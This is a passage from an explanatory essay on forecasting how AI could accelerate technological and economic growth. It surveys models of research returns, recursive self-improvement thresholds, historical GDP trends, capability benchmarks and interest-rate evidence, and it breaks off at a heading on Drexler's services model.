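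## Technological growth as the thing to describe

A machine smarter than everyone might barely change technological growth, while machines no smarter than ordinary workers might transform it. This is a reason to describe growth directly and ask how AI changes the rate at which technology advances.

### Christiano's two mechanisms

Paul Christiano set out this view in a short essay in 2014. He gave human-level AI more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime, and picked out three impacts that he thought mattered much more than any others:

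1. Growth will accelerate, probably at least tenfold.
2. Human wages will fall, probably very far.
3. Human values will no longer be the only goals shaping the future.

His example of faster growth was a four-year period that brings more change than the last 200 years. He described two ways this could happen.

One is automated research. Suppose a year of research halves the cost of running AI, and AI does the research. The same budget then buys twice as much AI, so the next halving takes six months and the one after that takes three. If this pattern continued, all the later halvings would take one more year in total, and progress would become infinitely fast. Christiano didn't expect that to happen, because ideas become harder to find and running twice as many AI systems doesn't necessarily produce an answer twice as fast. But he expected these limits to matter only far beyond the human level.

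The other is machines that build machines, which would speed up growth even if nobody discovered anything new, because a robot workforce could multiply much faster than a human one until it ran short of resources.

Christiano didn't expect any of the three impacts to arrive suddenly. Growth has sped up over most of history, and he thought wages would start falling long before everyone became unemployable. The better-than-human model expects a threshold, so he disagrees with it about how suddenly the change will come, but not about how large it will be.

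### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, starting soon after AI's total contribution to research matches that of humans.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological growth by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

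In this story, technology speeds up, but people think no faster than they did in the real twentieth century, and elections, treaties and deliberation don't speed up either. The danger comes from this mismatch. We can see the problem without knowing how intelligent the machines are, which is a good argument for treating the rate of progress as the main thing to forecast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse separate three processes that people often run together:

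- In an intelligence explosion, the abilities of AI systems grow extremely fast, possibly because AI improves AI.
- In a technology explosion, society's rate of technological progress rises a great deal and stays high.
- In an industrial explosion, factories, power plants and robots multiply extremely fast.

They expect each to drive the next. But any of them could stall, so evidence for an intelligence explosion isn't automatically evidence for the other two.

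### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much. Their trend estimates date from early 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 4.5 times |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times |
| Efficiency of running a model of fixed ability | About 10 times |
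| Computing power available for running models | 2.5 times |
| Human research effort | At most 1.04 times |

The third and fourth rows give the main result. If models of a given ability become ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power companies have for running them grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI researchers can grow 25-fold a year. Prices support the tenfold figure. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

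MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, since 2,400% a year is 600 times 4% a year. The difference looks smaller in doubling times. AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80, which is still enormous.

Such fast growth has little effect while AI does little of the research. If AI contributes 1% as much as people do, then at this rate it contributes 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much the year after that. A steady trend can therefore take AI's contribution from negligible to dominant in about two years, which may be why Christiano's smooth change and Vinge's sudden one are hard to tell apart without looking closely.

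Parity in this argument means that all the AI systems doing research together match the world's roughly ten million human researchers together. AI could reach parity through numbers alone, even if no system were cleverer than the best scientists. The argument still relies on a comparison with human abilities, because the AI systems must be able to do almost all the mental work that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one.

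For the decade after parity, they sketch two scenarios. In the conservative one, power shortages stop training runs from getting bigger, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30%. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage has ten billion-fold, but ten years of fivefold growth is about ten million-fold.) In the aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

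Even the conservative scenario assumes that effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and that models keep getting cheaper and better for ten years. In the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that scaling may well start to yield much less impressive results.

### The research equation

More research effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress. Economists often describe the relationship like this:

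growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology, which economists usually infer from how much an economy produces with given amounts of labour and capital.
- R is total research effort, human and machine.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps when it all happens at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the rate of progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this stepping on toes.
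- β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. They call this fishing out, because people catch the easiest ideas first.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold, then stays there. The square root of 100 is 10, so progress becomes ten times as fast. But as A rises, A^(−β) shrinks and progress slows. If β is 2.4 and technology was advancing at 1.25% a year, the rate jumps to 12.5%, halves in a little over three years, and is back at 1.25% after 30. Over those 30 years, technology advances as far as it would have in about 77 years at the old rate.

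A single increase in effort therefore causes a burst that fades. To keep progress at a steady pace, effort has to keep growing, and in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Now suppose that research effort rises in proportion to technology, because better technology supplies more and better researchers. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

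Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, technology grows at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated or assumed for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. With these values, technology in general falls well short of accelerating itself. Lasting acceleration would require a field with much better returns to research, or effort that grows much faster than technology does.

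MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario takes the second route. With their values, 4% annual growth in research effort produces 1.25% annual growth in technology. Growing technology ten times as fast initially requires 21.5 times the effort, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10. Sustaining that rate for a decade requires effort to grow by a further 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade. Together, the two steps multiply effort by about 620, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of technological progress in a decade takes at least a 600-fold increase.

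If effort grows smoothly from its present level, the first few years contribute less, so the required increase is larger, about 2,700-fold assuming constant growth. Either number is far smaller than ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in the decade.

### Experiments that can't be hurried

So far, the calculation treats research as pure thought and leaves out laboratories and slow experiments such as drug trials.

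MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, weighted at 70%, and physical labour and equipment, weighted at 30%. The weights come from the share of American research spending that pays for labour. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to grow 43% faster to sustain the same progress. They round this up, raising the required growth in thinking from about a thousandfold to ten thousandfold, and the growth they expect still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

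However, their formula for combining the two parts has an elasticity of substitution of one, while the economists who developed the task model thought a value below one was more natural. The elasticity matters more than any of the other numbers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort to only 3.3 times what the available laboratories and staff could otherwise support.

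MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention, in a footnote, a model suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers do the easily divided work first, and after that most additional researchers can only wait for experiments. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade would then be one that "no longer seems clear".

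The table shows the research equation's results for one decade under each assumption. Cognitive effort grows fivefold a year in every row, as in the conservative scenario.

| What research is like | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Thinking is all that research needs | About 280 |
| Physical inputs matter, with an elasticity of 1 | About 170 |
| Extra effort helps only logarithmically | About 38 |
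| Physical inputs matter, with an elasticity of 0.5 | About 20 |

(Ordinary progress is 1.25% a year and β is 2.4 throughout. Where physical inputs matter, they grow by 4% a year. The first row is slightly below MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure because it treats growth as continuous.)

Someone who expects 280 years of progress and someone who expects 20 can therefore agree about how capable AI will become and how many copies will run, but disagree about how laboratories will affect the pace of progress. Describing AI by its effect on technological growth doesn't commit anyone to a dramatic forecast, though even the bottom row is double the usual pace.

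MacAskill and Moorhouse give several answers. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even while particle physics made no progress. With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing its results. They could also reuse old data, or replace some experiments with simulations. An AI researcher could master several fields at once, or study one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

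These are good reasons to doubt the lowest figure in the table. But the point about averages is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hundred years of progress in which medicine, energy and transport barely advanced would be very different from the century that ended in 2025.

Physical inputs would probably not keep growing at only 4% a year either. If a shortage of laboratories were holding back such valuable research, investors would build more. Technology could then accelerate about as fast as people and machines could build things, and something like an industrial explosion might have to come before, or at least alongside, the technology explosion.

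### How fast industry could grow

If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, industry could expand without waiting for more workers.

They give two rough estimates of the speed. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of factories do this while the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

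The other estimate is of how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A good humanoid robot cost about $100,000 when the estimate was made. It could work almost around the clock, roughly five times the hours of an employee, so its work in a $50,000-a-year job would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs, the robot would pay for itself in under six months.

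This second estimate holds only for the first robots. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, and each new robot would earn less. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the boom would last only until the market was saturated. They also point out that some organisms multiply faster than robots would, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But fruit flies grow by eating food that is already rich in the chemicals they need, while a factory needs silicon and copper that must first be refined.

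### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

The aggressive scenario depends on AI improving its own software, the part of the argument closest to Good's intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this would accelerate AI progress. They rely on estimates that doubling research effort more than doubles software performance. This means that λ/β in the equation is above 1 for software, compared with about 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

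Such estimates call for caution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly. Some of the gains credited to better software may have been possible only because of bigger computers, which would make the returns to research look too high. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training a model but not of running it, so they could miss some of the benefit. Growth models of this kind have been tested against rates of a few per cent a year, far below those an explosion would involve.

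In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether recursive self-improvement sustains itself today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They show that machines able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improved. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

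Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- The return to research, which is λ/β. They use 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which makes this number 6.5 in the units of the formula.
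- The response of research effort to capability, meaning how much more research gets done when the best model gains one point. Nobody has measured this properly.

The condition holds if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Gaining a point takes roughly 15% more efficiency, and with a return of 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by that much. So if a model that is one point better makes research 15% more productive, it leads to a model that is another point better, and the process continues without outside help.

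Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure has recently been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very probably too high, partly because engineers' labour is only one input to research. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would take about a twelvefold gain.

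AI could speed up its own development considerably even if the feedback loop is below the threshold for an explosion. At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. If that product stayed constant, an initial gain would lead to a second gain 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the initial gain. In the long run, growth in human researchers and computing power would produce 2.5 times as much progress as it would without the feedback.

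The conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself is also fragile, because the 9% is an average and recent models probably help researchers much more per point than earlier ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which the efficiency of AI algorithms improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

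Even if an acceleration started, it could be brief, because Amdahl's law also applies to training a model. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power, the total computing power needed can fall by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing software run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as finding a new design for the model itself.

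The acceleration could also stay confined to AI research. A system might become very good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. The wider economy would then not speed up, and someone watching only the benchmarks would greatly overestimate how fast society was changing.

### Diminishing returns and physical limits

The philosopher Thorstad makes the broadest case against sustained acceleration. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its leading defenders haven't supplied.

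One of Thorstad's examples is Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to fall as the machine improves. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and supposed that roughly constant effort had produced such doublings. Thorstad replies that the effort rose greatly, and that by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971. Drug research has also become less productive. A billion dollars of it, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

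These are serious objections to an intelligence explosion driven by self-improving AI. They are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which assumes no self-improvement and already accounts for diminishing returns through β. The history of chips slightly supports the scenario. Transistors kept shrinking for four decades because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold, and effort that grew fivefold a year would increase that much in less than two years. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

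He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ratings in chess and Go and scores in protein folding and weather prediction have risen by roughly equal steps as the computing power behind them multiplied. Cunningham and colleagues assume the same pattern in their calculation, where every tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same 15 points. The loop can still sustain itself if each point multiplies research productivity by enough. Linear gains therefore don't rule out an explosion, but those who defend the idea must say how large that multiplier is.

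Thorstad's demand for evidence about the long run is harder to answer. A few years of acceleration would show only that the first improvements were easy. His example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Nobody has data on what happens to research after AI has improved itself a thousandfold, so estimates of current returns can't show how long an acceleration would last.

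Physical limits will eventually stop any acceleration, so what matters is how far away they are. Some are close. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training to run into power shortages and other obstacles after training runs grow by another factor of about 10,000. Software may have more room to improve, since by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood.

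Energy production also has a lot of room to grow, but fast growth would use up that room quickly. Humanity produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If production grew by 30% a year, it would increase a hundredfold in less than 18 years and would equal all of that sunlight in about 35.

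## What past growth and present measurements show

Describing AI by its effect on economic growth only helps if someone can measure that effect. Estimates of world output over thousands of years show growth speeding up enormously. Over the past sixty years, however, world economic growth has slowed while computers have improved rapidly. Each side of the argument emphasises different facts from this record.

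### Ten thousand years of output

The usual starting point is *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), in which the economist J. Bradford De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. One of his series values output in the standard way, and another adds value for goods that didn't exist in 1800. The table shows the average doubling times that follow from his figures.

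| Period | Doubling time, standard measure | Doubling time, counting new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1,770 years | 1,770 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 1,070 years | 1,070 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 680 years | 680 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 190 years | 190 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 60 years | 38 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 36 years | 26 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 18 years | 15 years |

Christiano used De Long's data to support his forecast of faster growth. He estimated that the growth rate had doubled about once for every one and a half doublings of the economy. If that continued, output would become infinite sometime in the twenty-first century. He didn't consider this extrapolation a meaningful forecast, and concluded only that much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone, since it has happened before.

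### Steps or a smooth curve

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same record as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, each far faster than the one before. It fits three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years under fully developed industry. Farming was therefore about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were faster than industry by a factor in that range, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

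This forecast is based on two transitions. Hanson adds a third, from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, but brain size isn't economic output. The forecast also depends on the version of the model. In another version, which fits almost as well, industry doubles output every 15 years and the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years.

The version with the 6.3-year doubling time predicted faster growth than the world has since had. In it, the world moves slowly from farming to industry and reaches the midpoint in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.7% a year, the average of the two modes' growth rates. World growth was about 3% a year in the 2010s. De Long's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include, would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

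David Roodman, then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth acceleration to the record. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from a simple relation and adds random shocks:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s sets the scale, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The economy grows at a constant rate if B is zero, but if B is above zero, it grows faster as it gets bigger and output reaches infinity on a definite date.

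Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, the one after that about 9, and the whole infinite series about 63. When the model starts from 2019 output, its median date for infinite output is 2047.

Output can't become infinite, so Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could either grow enormously or collapse. He also thinks steady growth is harder to explain. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Standard growth models produce such steady growth only when economists assume it.

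The model fits recent data poorly. Its growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before output reaches infinity. This implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, when 28 years were left, and nearly 9% by 2026. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman himself reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than on at least nine in ten of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and that it has been unusually low since 1990.

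Whether past growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve seems to matter more for the forecast than Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* allows. The note argues that both patterns point to a dramatic acceleration this century, though it accepts that the case is somewhat weaker if growth came in steps. But a smooth feedback loop gives a reason to expect more acceleration, while two or three past jumps don't explain why there should be another.

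### How good the ancient figures are

Nobody measured world income before the nineteenth century. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of income per person. He assumed the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth, so his ancient output figures are calculated from population figures.

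The population figures aren't independent of one another either. De Long found that the main authorities mostly agreed, but warned that their agreement didn't make them right. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for dates before 1500. McEvedy and Jones said of their own estimates, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson (2000) points out that for dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on speculation that was already forty years old.

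A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. De Long's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed down.

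This was one of the main issues in the debate under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that one simple equation can describe ten thousand years of history. Roodman praised the radiocarbon research Garfinkel had collected, which suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over. He also conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

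Economic growth must have been tiny for nearly all of history, regardless of how many people lived in the Roman Empire, because at 3% a year output increases about seven-trillion-fold in a thousand years. The world economy has certainly moved to much faster growth at least once, but the data can't show whether growth had been accelerating steadily beforehand.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The data for recent decades are far better, and they support the other side. Vinding points out that the world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% a year in the 2010s. He cites this slowdown as evidence that thinking isn't the main bottleneck, since computers improved greatly over the same period.

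He also argues that the slowdown has no precedent. In De Long's estimates, every earlier period in which the economy doubled three times ended with faster growth than it began with. One such period ran from about 600 BC to 1715. The economy has also doubled about three times since 1960, but it now grows more slowly than it did then. Vinding thinks models like Roodman's miss more than they appear to on a graph marked in years, because those sixty years are a very small part of ten thousand but include three doublings, a large part of modern growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend.

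Slower population growth explains about one percentage point of the roughly two-point fall. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The rest of the fall comes from slower growth in output per person. Some of that slowdown was probably inevitable, because countries such as Japan were catching up with richer ones in the 1960s and could do so only once.

Population may also matter indirectly. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended when people became rich enough to have fewer children. Critics of Vinding argue that AI could restart it, because an economy that can use its output to build machine researchers no longer depends on births. AI Impacts also notes that falling birth rates might have a different effect once machines can substitute for human labour. Vinding replies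 that innovations per person have also fallen, and that even a fast-growing population of machines may not make up for that decline.

### Vinding's forecast about hardware

In 2022 Vinding expected slowing progress in computer hardware to hold AI back. The world's fastest supercomputer was by then about ten times slower than it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued, and progress in clock speeds, storage costs and energy efficiency had also slowed. Since better software had depended on better hardware, he expected software progress to slow too.

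In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues examined 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months. About half of that growth came from better chips and half from using more of them.

Vinding was closer to right in expecting companies to rely on buying more equipment, at rising cost. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of the leading systems had both doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion and used 300 megawatts. By September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put its successor at about 946 megawatts. The cost trend didn't slow when Vinding expected, but it must slow at some point, because ten more annual doublings would raise the price of one machine from $7 billion to about $7 trillion.

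### Why the same history persuades both sides

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about AI's future are mostly disagreements about history. They call the two camps transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics. In their view, three questions divide the camps:

- whether machines can have real intelligence at all, and whether people could recognise it
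- how far back, and how far ahead, a forecaster should look
- whether innovations will appear faster or slower than the obstacles to further progress

Past growth suggests different futures depending largely on the period someone chooses. Growth in world output has accelerated over the past ten thousand years but slowed since 1960. American income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820.

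The choice of curve also matters. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees technology as a series of S-curves, in which each invention levels off but the next rises more steeply, so overall progress is exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the overall pattern is itself an S-curve. Early on, nobody can tell which is right, because a quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

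Fitting an S-curve is also unreliable once growth has started to slow. Suppose the growth rate falls linearly as output rises, reaching zero at a ceiling. If growth was 5% in 1960 and is 3% today, and output rose eightfold in between, the ceiling would be little more than twice today's output. Few people believe it is that low, and falling birth rates could also explain the slowdown.

Fisher and Severini describe forecasts that predicted too much growth and others that predicted too little. The historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

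Both sides accept some of the same evidence but interpret it differently. Skeptics cite the estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Roodman accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but replies that growth can still accelerate if people, capital and technology all expand together, because each makes the others more productive.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the answers to their three questions are "not liable to scientific proof", and that the most confident predictions of transformation involve a kind of faith in technology. This is a fair criticism of people who call the outcome inevitable, but it is too strong as a general conclusion. Growth rates would be visibly different depending on whether obstacles or innovations prevailed, even if it took decades to be sure which had.

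People can also act without resolving this uncertainty. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report by Tom Davidson, includes what he calls an ignorance perspective, in which even someone who distrusts every detailed theory of growth should give some probability to another large change in growth, because such changes have happened before. Davidson thought there was more than a 10% chance of growth above 30% a year before 2100. He thought it more likely, with a probability of at least 25%, that the economy would by then be doubling only about every 50 years.

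### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up the market value of what an economy produces and covers nearly everything people pay for. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* gives a world series from AD 1 to 2025. But GDP is a poor measure of what new goods are worth. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending went on types of goods that didn't exist in 1800. He wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his present income if he could spend it only on things made before then, although the standard method would count him as no poorer.

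He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He admitted that this factor was somewhat arbitrary, and it greatly changes the nineteenth-century figures in his table. Free goods are even harder to measure. If an AI system gives someone free legal advice that would have cost $300, GDP may fall by $300 even though that person is better off.

GDP can also rise before AI has done anything useful. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output that year, whether or not the machines inside ever make anyone more productive.

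### Measuring capability directly

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software work. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts, and calls this the model's time horizon.

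| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

(The GPT-4 and GPT-5 horizons are from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

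Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon rose 61-fold, though both describe the same progress. The index has no natural zero, so a rise from 125.8 to 150 doesn't mean capability grew by 19%. Epoch reports that the best score has climbed about 14 points a year since September 2024. This shows steady progress on the index's scale, but it doesn't show how much a point is worth to an employer.

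A time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that people understand, and recent estimates have it doubling about every four months. It still compares machines with people, but it uses human work as a scale rather than as a level to surpass. It also requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR itself considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

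### What the laboratories report

AI companies can see their own research speed, which neither measure captures. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

These figures describe who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is compatible with its engineers' belief that AI made them about four times as productive. If a project's time is split evenly between their work and waiting for experiments, a fourfold gain in their productivity makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

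The laboratories know more about their research than outsiders do, but they have reasons to impress investors and reassure regulators. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A year-by-year record of how long comparable research projects took would be more informative than any of these percentages.

### What interest rates suggest

Investors have money at stake on future growth, and interest rates should reflect what they expect. People who think they will be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Economists often write this as

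r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. They added that an expected catastrophe should also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates in rich countries are still far below 30%.

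Christiano had already answered a reader who made a similar argument. He agreed that market prices implied a low probability of an AI boom, but doubted that the market was good at pricing thirty-year debt, because traders must lock up their money for a long time and get almost no feedback on whether they are right. He thought the price mostly reflected general opinion, and he had bet a small sum against long-term American government bonds. Interest rates are therefore useful evidence of what investors believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. A moderate rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, because heavy government borrowing or a rush to build data centres could cause it without any change in long-run growth.

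### Fast capabilities and slow growth

AI capability has risen quickly on every direct measure since 2023, while the world economy has kept growing at about 3% a year, with no clear change. Both can be true for several reasons.

AI may still be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect GDP growth. If fully automated production made up 0.1% of world output and doubled every year, it would at first add about 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. But after seven years it would be more than a tenth of the economy and would add over ten points a year. A participant in the debate under Garfinkel's post made the same argument with similar numbers.

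Firms need time to reorganise around any new technology, so in the early years a delay would look much like a bottleneck. But if bottlenecks are the main cause, capability could keep rising for decades while growth barely moved. The coding studies, in which far more code led to only slightly more finished software, fit the bottleneck explanation best.

Mismeasurement is less convincing as the main cause. De Long's fourfold adjustment, which he called large, comes to about 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries. For true growth to rise from 3% to 6% without appearing in GDP figures, the yearly error would have to be more than four times as large. However, some of the error may be in the benchmarks. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, so the scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness.

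Scale, delay and bottlenecks probably all play a part, and present data can't separate their effects. Growth of 3% in 2026 is consistent with both an explosion in the 2030s and no explosion at all. A better early test would be growth within the industries that use AI most. If output there doesn't grow faster even after firms have had years to reorganise, small scale and delay will become much less plausible as explanations.

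## AI as a network of services and institutions

A growth rate measures how fast a civilisation's abilities are rising, but not how they are organised. Growth of 30% a year could come from one machine that does most of the thinking, or from millions of programs, firms and people that each do a little. Several writers expect something closer to the second, and they think the idea of a single superintelligent mind misleads people about how advanced AI will develop and who will control it.

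### Drexler's services model

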